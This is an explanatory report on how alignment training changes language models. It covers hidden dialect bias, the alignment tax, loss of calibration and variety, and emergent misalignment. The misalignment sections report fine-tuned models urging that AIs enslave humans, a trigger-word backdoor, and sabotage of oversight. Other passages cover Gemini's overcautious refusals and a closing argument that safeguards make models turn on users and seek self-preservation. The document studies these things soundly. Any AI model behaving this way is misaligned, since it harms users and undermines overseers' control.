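Models also learn from web text to associate groups of people with traits, jobs or crimes. Developers train them not to express the offensive associations, and models now usually answer direct questions about race carefully. Researchers test for these associations indirectly by examining the decisions a model makes when the group is never mentioned.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics. In the original test, people heard the same message in two accents and then described the speakers. Any difference in their descriptions showed their attitude towards the accents. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, then asked about the person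 who had written it.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, set out the calculation for texts with matching content. For each trait t, it is:

**association score = average of log [ p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English) ]**

Here p is the model's probability for the trait as the next word after a prompt such as "He says '…'. He is". A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English, and zero means the dialect makes no difference on average. If a trait is twice as probable after the African American English text as after its counterpart, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

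Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions. In an imagined trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the models chose between life imprisonment and death for a murderer, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for users of African American English and 22.8% for users of Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Yet Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) point out in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that the same systems describe African Americans in positive terms when asked directly.

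In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a test closer to the ones psychologists give people. They gave a model two names or group labels and a list of words, and asked it to put one of the two beside each word. In a second test, the model made a decision about two people, such as who should take which job. They tested eight aligned models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed stereotyped patterns in all four areas, although they did well on standard tests that ask about bias directly.

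Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite later research to argue that most of these biases have persisted or grown in newer models. They wrote their article to call for regulation and ran no new experiment, and one of the three authors owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models.

### Whether alignment strengthens hidden stereotypes

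Comparing aligned models with one another cannot show whether alignment caused a hidden stereotype or left it in place. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. Explicit prompts asked the model how strongly it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The table gives the share of responses that linked "black", or a name typical of Black Americans, with something negative.

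| Prompt | Unbiased result | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit pairing of "black" and "white" | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit pairing, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | 50% | – | 38.5% |
| Implicit pairing, with the words marked as colours | 50% | – | 93.6% |

Alignment sharply reduced explicit bias but raised the score on the ambiguous word-pairing task. The last two rows suggest why. The aligned model responded to "black" and "white" almost exactly as it did when the prompt identified them as colours. When names clearly indicated race, the stereotype reversed slightly.

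Sun and colleagues propose that alignment teaches a model to read ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as colours. If the model does not represent race in such a prompt, nothing activates its training to avoid the stereotype. They looked for this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by moving the base and aligned models' activations for the two words into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned model's activations shifted the answer towards colour, while the base model's favoured neither meaning strongly.

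The researchers reduced the implicit bias of the aligned 8-billion-parameter model by making it more aware of race. When they replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a prompt that was plainly about race, its implicit bias score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the two words as racial terms was more effective, lowering the score to 42.4%, close to the 50% expected from random pairing.

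Fine-tuning only the early layers worked equally well and did less damage elsewhere. It also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. It raised the share of explicit prompts that got no clear answer from 0.7% to 3.7%, whereas training all the layers raised it to 16.8%.

The results have a less alarming interpretation. If the aligned model takes "black" to mean a colour, pairing it with "guilty" or "unpleasant" reflects how English uses colour words, and may not affect how the model treats people. Sun and colleagues count such a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but a model that produces these pairings would not necessarily discriminate against an applicant named DeShawn.

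The proposed mechanism is also based on a different model from the one in the main experiment. The aligned 8-billion-parameter model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit questions, which made race much more obvious, so recognising race was not enough to stop it from agreeing with stereotypes.

To test how alignment affects dialect prejudice, Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference-training methods. They used data meant to make models helpful and harmless, and measured the association scores before and after. The base model already linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. This pattern persisted under every method, and also with longer training, different preference data and preference data translated into African American English. A second base model, Mistral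 7B, had a different pattern and kept it after training.

Association scores for personality traits changed less when SFT came before DPO. With DPO alone, they rose by 0.175 on average when the texts had matching content, which multiplies the ratio of probabilities by about 1.19. With SFT first, the average change was 0.053, a factor of about 1.05. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT makes existing biases harder to change. Meta's own aligned version of Llama 3, which had far more post-training, had a flatter pattern but a new imbalance, associating nearly all the traits with Standard American English.

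The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about whether alignment makes hidden bias worse. The difference may come from their tests, since the word "black" has a second meaning and a dialect does not. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, and they acknowledge that harmlessness and safety data could not be expected to remove covert bias completely. The safest conclusion from both studies is that alignment changes a model's statements about a group far more reliably than the associations behind its other choices.

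### A correction that overruled the historical record

Developers can also overcorrect. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced images of people of colour when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers or the founders of the United States. Google stopped the app from generating images of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

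According to Raghavan, Google wanted varied results for general requests. Someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity, and image generators often repeat the narrow defaults of their training data. He said two things went wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and the model had become more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests.

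Raghavan did not specify what the tuning changed. If Google changed the image model's weights, the errors were a case of fine-tuning overriding what the model had learned. Many outside observers suspected instead that the app added words about diversity to users' requests before passing them to the model. In that case, the model could have drawn the soldiers accurately but was following an altered request. A developer can stop altering requests at once, while reversing a change to the weights usually requires more training.

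The same correction was useful for football players but produced inaccurate results for historical figures, because Google had not specified when factual accuracy should take priority.

### Who decides which facts give way

Governments have started to make some of these decisions for developers. According to Qiu and colleagues, China's 2023 Interim Measures for public generative AI services require conformity with state ideology and bar politically sensitive content. Ko traces the wider restrictions to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and to 2020 rules on online content, which forbid material that "incites subversion of state power" or "endangers national security". The government says it aims to protect national security and the public interest while letting the technology develop. The Interim Measures also tell developers to make their training data more truthful and accurate, so Chinese companies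 have to pursue accuracy while avoiding some accurate statements.

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. The order's stated reason is that Americans will depend on AI for information and that social agendas can make its output less accurate. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

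In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting the two principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The requirement covers what the government buys, so a company can still sell a different model to the public, whereas China's rules apply to services offered to the public.

China's policy forbids certain statements whether or not they are true, while the American order makes truth the standard. Somebody still has to decide which answers are true and which express an ideology. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, which many critics of the order would call a political judgement.

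Ko's study tested political positions as well as facts. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Taiwan's self-government is a fact, but Beijing and many other governments do not accept its sovereignty, so a model could fail for describing the dispute neutrally. Ko personally did most of the scoring.

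DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko infers from this that DeepSeek's developers deliberately aimed official Chinese views at foreigners, but ten questions are too few to show intent. Ko also reports a difference between languages in 15 of the 17 models, although at least four models scored the same in both.

The developer sets the answer where no government does. MINT Research reports that Lazar, one of the researchers behind *Blind Refusal*, sees much alignment work as governing users. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who would prefer models to represent their users as a lawyer represents a client. A lawyer would probably have told the school employee the options. But lawyers also refuse to help clients commit crimes, so a developer who took this approach would still have to decide which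 rules a user may break.

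## Costs in capability, calibration and variety

Safety training can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, because it changes weights that the model also uses for those tasks. Developers intend at least some of a model's refusals and altered answers, but they don't intend this loss, which researchers call the alignment tax.

### Measuring the alignment tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax by a subtraction:

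**alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training**

The alignment tax is the drop in a model's score on a set of general tests after safety training. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly before the training and 66% afterwards has a tax of 4 percentage points. If the score rises, the tax is negative.

An average over several tests can hide a large loss on one of them. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. With DPO, its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 71.1 to 66.2. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, it fell from 67.3 to 41.2. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose slightly, from 22.9 to 23.6. SFT lowered scores less, by about 10 points on IFEval and about 1 on MMLU.

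The definition begins with a pretrained model, but this Llama model had already been through Meta's own post-training, so the experiment measured how much performance a finished chat model lost when given more safety training. Tests also usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model can lose points without losing any knowledge.

Nor does the subtraction identify the cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a similar definition for reasoning models and attributes any drop directly to safety alignment. But further training of almost any kind can damage what a model learned earlier, and Sun and colleagues list data selection, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks among other possible causes. To isolate the effect of the safety data, researchers need a second copy of the model, trained in the same way and for as long on something else:

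**cost of the safety data = score after other training − score after safety training**

Few studies include that second copy.

### Losses in early chat models

Askell and others were the first to study the alignment tax, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI measured the tax in InstructGPT a year later and found that training on human preferences (RLHF) had made the model worse at reading comprehension and at translating French, among other tasks.

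OpenAI's remedy was the mixing-in of pretraining updates mentioned earlier, which added a term to the KL-penalised objective:

**J = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]**

In the new term, z is a passage of pretraining text, and log π(z) is higher when the model predicts that passage well. γ sets the term's weight. Adding this term reduced the capability losses more effectively than increasing β did, probably because the KL penalty applies only to answers to the reinforcement-learning prompts. It therefore does little to preserve skills that those prompts seldom require, such as translation.

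Mixing in other data can also dilute the new training. Sun and colleagues tried a variant of the remedy, adding 10,000 general chat examples to their DPO data. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, recovered from 41.2 to 64.5. But its score on StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model resists harmful requests, fell from 97.7 to 57.3, almost as low as the 56.6 it scored before any of this training.

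Lin and others found in 2023 that RLHF made language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). To counter this, Lin's group merged the weights of models from before and after RLHF.

The alignment tax seemed to be much smaller for larger models. Bai and others at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered the scores of small models but not those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The instruction-tuning research mentioned earlier found the opposite, but only in models of up to 7 billion parameters. All these models are now long out of date.

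### The safety tax on reasoning models

Researchers returned to the question in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that other researchers had trained to reason. They fine-tuned it on one of two datasets, making five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. DirectRefusal puts the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while SafeChain uses long reasoning written by a larger reasoning model.

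| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the drop in the first column is from 12 correct answers to 4 or 9. The other columns are based on more questions and also show declines. After DirectRefusal fine-tuning, the model reasoned worse than the chat model it was built from, so it had lost more reasoning ability than its reasoning training had added.

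Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second, but it looks less consistent in their results on two other models. Training on SafeChain lowered the LIMO model's GPQA score by 8 points without making it any safer (30.5% harmful answers, up from 29.5%). It lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point. The researchers suggest that this drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, so the text already resembled the model's own.

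Xie and colleagues tested that idea on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training. They had the model restate each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words, filtered out failed attempts, and trained it on the rest.

| Safety data | Reasoning score, original wording | Reasoning score, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
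| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

On three tests of harmful requests, the average rate of safe answers was above 96% with either wording, compared with 38% before safety training. Both versions taught refusal of the same requests, so the mismatch in wording accounts for about 30 of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal, but only 3 of the 17 lost with STAR-1. Restating the examples may also have changed the length of the reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the effects of length and style.

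Some of the lost points probably come from replies without a usable answer. MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, usually offers ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%, but the model trained on R1-ACT's original wording scored 4.3%. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and many replies may have run out of space or ended in an unusable form.

Even when the safety data was written in the model's own words, training on it lowered the model's score by between 9 and 16 points. Neither study trained a copy of the model on the same amount of harmless data, so their results don't show how much of this drop a thousand examples on some other subject would have caused.

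### Separating safety data from other training

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) provide that kind of comparison for preference training in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, although their study had a different purpose. They used a 2022 Anthropic dataset with separate sets of preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, each containing about 43,000 pairs of answers. They trained two chat models on each set with the same DPO recipe, then averaged each model's scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics.

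| Model | Before | After helpfulness training | After harmlessness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.5% | 79.2% | 80.0% |

Harmlessness training lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points, using the subtraction at the start of this section. That drop was 0.1 points larger than the one from helpfulness training. For Qwen, the drop from harmlessness training was 0.8 points smaller than the one from helpfulness training. Kim and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their figures suggest that nearly all of the drop came from preference training in general and hardly any from its focus on safety.

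The amount of training mattered far more. When the researchers used a random 5% of the harmlessness pairs, Llama lost 1.1 points instead of 5.4. Its alignment, measured by how often it gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, still rose 7.0 points, compared with 8.7 for the full set.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the pairs into five groups by how strongly the original model already favoured one answer. Llama lost 0.08 points when trained on the group with the weakest preferences and 3.48 when trained on the group with the strongest. Pairs in which the model already preferred the right answer did more damage than pairs that overruled its preference, though they count overruling as a risk too. Training on pairs the model already gets right strengthens an existing preference and teaches it almost nothing.

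*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found no loss of capability from alignment training. It compares two reinforcement-learning runs that used the same amount of computing, one of which replaced 5% of its training mix with alignment-focused data. That run scored higher on every capability test reported, including GPQA (76.2% against 71.5%) and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering (30.5% against 23.4%). Chance differences between runs may explain part of the lead. The alignment data also targeted beneficial traits in general, so the result is weak evidence about training that consists mostly of refusals. Still, including a small share of alignment data in a larger mix seems to harm capability much less than adding a separate safety stage at the end.

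### Calibration

A model's confidence in its answers can become less accurate even if its test scores don't change. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives 100 answers a probability of 80% each, about 80 of them should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Suppose the gap is 0.20 for one group of 100 answers. If the model gives another 100 answers a probability of 60% and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is 0, and the ECE is 0.10.

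OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the calibration of the base and post-trained models on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, or from less than one percentage point to about seven.

The formula for KL-penalised training shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right in 70% of such cases. If the reward for A is 0.1 higher and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7, which raises its probability to 86%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. The same would happen on any subject, so safety data is not needed to explain the loss. OpenAI's comparison covered its post-training as a whole and cannot show whether safety data added to the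 loss.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites research from 2022 and 2023 in which calibration worsened during tuning. In the 2022 work, Kadavath and others at Anthropic found that a simple rescaling of an RLHF model's probabilities largely restored their calibration, so the training had apparently distorted the model's information about its own reliability without destroying it. This evidence is old, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a closed model without access to its base version.

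People who cannot see a model's probabilities often ask it the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, ten samples from an aligned model all amounted to the same answer, so agreement could not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities still helped slightly, with an AUC of 0.603, where guessing scores 0.5.

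Liu got the 40% figure by comparing the wording of answers to decide whether they were the same. Comparing their embeddings instead gave 79%. The finding also covers only one way of estimating confidence. Liu cites other research in which instruction tuning improved the confidence that models state in words.

### Why answers become more alike

Giving the same answer ten times is a problem when the answer may be wrong, and also when the user wants ideas. Suppose a base model is equally likely to use any of ten plots for a story, and one plot earns a reward 0.2 higher than the others. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, that plot's share rises from 10% to 45%. With a reward gap of 0.5, it rises to 94%.

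KL-penalised reinforcement learning can aim at a distribution with more than one peak, because texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* cites an argument that it can only aim at a single peak, which would make the narrowing inevitable. This is too strong if taken literally, but a reward model seldom gives two texts exactly the same score, and when the weight of the KL penalty, β, is small, a slight difference is enough to strongly favour the higher-scoring text.

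The differences also tend to favour the same kind of text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that attributes the loss of variety to human annotators' preference for familiar content. A plot common in the pretraining text then starts with a higher probability and also receives a higher reward. One result is that models use certain phrases and character names, which critics call "slop", far more often than people do.

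### How much variety post-training removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average variety left after each stage, as a share of the base model's.

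| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (reasoning) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (ordinary chat) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | 93% |

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety. Its training mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, and many different texts can earn the same reward by reaching a correct answer.

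The data seem to affect variety more than the method does. Think and Instruct went through the same three stages, but Think lost most of its variety in SFT, where its examples came from only two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's SFT version and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. DPO then removed much of what had been restored.

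Liu blames DPO more directly. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, the share of questions whose ten sampled answers were all equivalent rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But Tülu 3, which also went through DPO, reached only 0.5%, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B reached 28.5%, up from 1.0% in its base version. Such large differences between developers also suggest that how much variety a model loses depends mostly on the post-training recipe.

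Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. A base model that solves a problem half the time produces many different ones. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among the correct answers only. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 38% of the drop on short programming tasks and 83% on instruction following. The rest came from removing errors.

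Post-training reduced variety even in fiction, where there are no wrong answers to remove. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the post-trained models. A judging model preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time. They are better for a reader who wants one story, but an editor who receives thousands would notice the sameness. Think's vocabulary became more varied as the content of its stories converged, so counting different words would not have revealed the loss. On prompts from PRISM, which concern contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety.

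Neither study isolates the effect of safety data. Safety prompts were only a small part of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data, and variety also fell in mathematics and summarisation, where models rarely refuse. Zephyr's preference training targeted helpfulness, yet its answers also became less varied. General post-training is therefore the more likely cause of most of the loss. Safety training probably adds to it on the subjects it covers, because refusals are so similar to each other.

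Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot solve the problem only with changes made after training. When they made Think answer without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy fell and its variety did not return. However, Liu describes a prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, that recovered 66.8% of a base model's variety without any retraining. This suggests that post-training has suppressed, rather than erased, much of the range that the model learned in pretraining.

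## How training on a narrow rule changes behaviour elsewhere

A base model learns from text by many kinds of author, including patient teachers, internet trolls and novelists writing villains. To predict this text, the model has to learn which habits go together. A person who gives dangerous medical advice on purpose, for example, is probably unkind in other ways too. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour can therefore make it adopt other habits of someone who behaves that way. These habits can appear in response to prompts that have almost nothing in common with the training data, whereas refusals tend to spread to prompts that share vocabulary with the training prompts.

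### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this works. Each training example is evidence about who is speaking:

**new odds of malice = old odds × P(example | malicious speaker) / P(example | careful speaker)**

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant it imitates is malicious. In each training example, a user asks for code and the assistant's answer contains a hidden security flaw. If a malicious programmer would write such an answer half the time, and a careful one would do so by mistake one time in 100, each example multiplies the odds by 50. After three examples, the odds are about 125 to 1 that the assistant is malicious.

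The examples fit a programmer who is malicious about code but kind about everything else just as well as they fit a generally malicious one. But web text contains few people of the first kind, so that character starts out much less likely, and examples that fit both equally well don't change their relative odds.

Now suppose the user asks for flawed code to show to a computer security class. Careful and malicious programmers would both supply it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

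These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not calculate odds over characters, but the picture leads to two testable predictions. Narrow training should have broad effects, and an innocent reason for the behaviour should prevent them.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, gives an example in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI: when asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, the model replied that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment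 and extends it.

In the controls Evans describes, training on secure code produced no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. Training on insecure code also produced almost no misalignment when the prompts asked for it and gave a reason for wanting it. The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with one that had lost its safeguards. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply stopped following its safety training.

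In another version, Betley's group linked the insecure code to a trigger word. The model gave aligned answers 99.9% of the time without the trigger, but was more misaligned than the original insecure-code model when the trigger was present. A test that never included the trigger would have missed this misalignment.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on incorrect answers in any of the eight fields produced misaligned answers, while training on correct answers produced none. When asked for ten quick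 ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but code required 75% bad data. Small models are also susceptible. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent in 99% of them.

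Most of this training data was artificial, and more realistic data had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The models are also old, so these rates do not describe current products.

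### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on whole answers, which might carry subtle traces of malice from the model that generated them. Wang and colleagues ruled out these traces as the explanation for broad misalignment by using reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model, o3-mini, generated its own answers and received only a score for each. Rewarding incorrect answers still produced broad misalignment. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the model already had a representation of general misalignment and that little feedback was needed to activate it.

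*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Soligo and others (2026) between a general solution, in which the model becomes misaligned everywhere, and a narrow one. The general solution was much easier to reach by Soligo and others' measures of efficiency and stability.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution themselves. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. If a narrow solution were easy to find, some runs should have learned the bad advice as well as the others while staying better aligned on other subjects. They found no meaningful difference of this kind between runs. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the bad answers, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. However, this search used only one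 model and one dataset, and varied only the step sizes.

The broad change is also easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are therefore at least partly separate.

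### Stating a purpose during training

The control with a stated reason suggests a way to limit the spread, which *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) turns into a method. The researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the fine-tuning prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. For example, if the prompts tell the model to write in Spanish, the instruction accounts for the Spanish answers in the training data, so the model can fit the data without learning to always write in Spanish.

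The paper's explanation is that when the instruction already makes the model likely to show the trait, its predictions are closer to the training answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Only instructions that matched the trait worked, which suggests that the effect came from their meaning rather than from the extra text alone.

Even with this method, the model may still learn the trait and show it when something in a prompt resembles the instruction, much as the trigger word worked in Betley's experiment. Instructions aimed at one trait can also affect another. Asking for Spanish changed how strongly models learned to write in capital letters, and the researchers could not explain why. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the method works in reinforcement learning.

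### Does post-training select a character?

These results have led some researchers to see post-training as choosing among characters. On this view, a base model can imitate many speakers, and post-training makes the helpful assistant far more likely than the rest. Narrow fine-tuning can then make a different character more likely. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes these characters as "personas" that a model learns from its training data.

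Wang and colleagues looked for features inside GPT-4o that affect misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from some of the model's pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad advice and steered the model with each. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding one of these to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made that model safer.

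The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several other features were active on sarcasm. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice also mentioned alternative characters, including a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning more often than the original model did.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. Fine-tuning on bad data also weakened features connected with safety and the model's identity as an assistant. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains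 and domination.

This is good evidence that features learned in pretraining help cause emergent misalignment, but weaker evidence that those features amount to characters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern. The "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it state more falsehoods. A mixture of separate tendencies would fit these results as well as a single villainous character. Finding stories about villains in the corpus also does not show that a model trained without them would behave differently.

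Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona account may describe a correlation rather than a mechanism. They fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions in an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused the most misalignment, but the answers with the most upvotes caused some too. This is hard to explain as the model taking on a bad character, because a helpful chemist is not obviously a bad character. Perhaps any training on a new style of answer weakens what the model learned in safety training, as earlier work on harmless fine-tuning found.

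Both pretraining and the fine-tuning data influence which questions a fine-tuned model answers badly. Zhang and colleagues compared seven fine-tuned models with the base model on 320 questions about harmful subjects. If fine-tuning merely returned a model to its pretrained state, its answers should resemble the base model's. However, the average safety scores of all seven models differed significantly from the base model's. Across individual questions, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the base model's, which would account for about 9% of the variation.

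Zhang and colleagues cite two explanations from other researchers that do not involve characters. In one, the training answers share a harmful direction with other prompts. In the other, fine-tuning releases harmful abilities that earlier training had compressed in the weights. These explanations may be compatible with the character account, since a shared direction could appear in the model's behaviour as a character. The character account is still useful because it correctly predicts that the apparent reason for a behaviour affects how far it spreads.

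### Do misuse safeguards turn models against their users?

All the experiments above taught models to do something bad. Simeon Campos argued in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (November 2026, posted as simeon_c) that teaching models not to do something bad can also have harmful side effects. He thinks strong safeguards against misuse make models act against their own users when the work comes close to a forbidden subject, such as hacking.

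Campos bases this on an incident involving his cofounder, known as Davidad. By his account, an AI system's misaligned behaviour amounted to telling Davidad "I'm afraid I can't do that", the computer's line when it defies an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two days later, Campos concluded that the safeguards were directly responsible. The post doesn't include a log of the exchange, the developer's explanation or any test of the cause.

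His argument has five steps:

1. Developers train models to refuse forbidden requests even under skilled and persistent attack. No human resists manipulation so consistently.
2. Resistance this strong requires deeply embedded values that make a model "paranoid" about anything near the forbidden subject. Campos compares the effect to trauma.
3. A model in this state does more than refuse. It acts against its user and may develop "Omohundro drives", the tendencies towards self-preservation and gaining power that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in goal-directed AI.
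4. This is what happened to Davidad.
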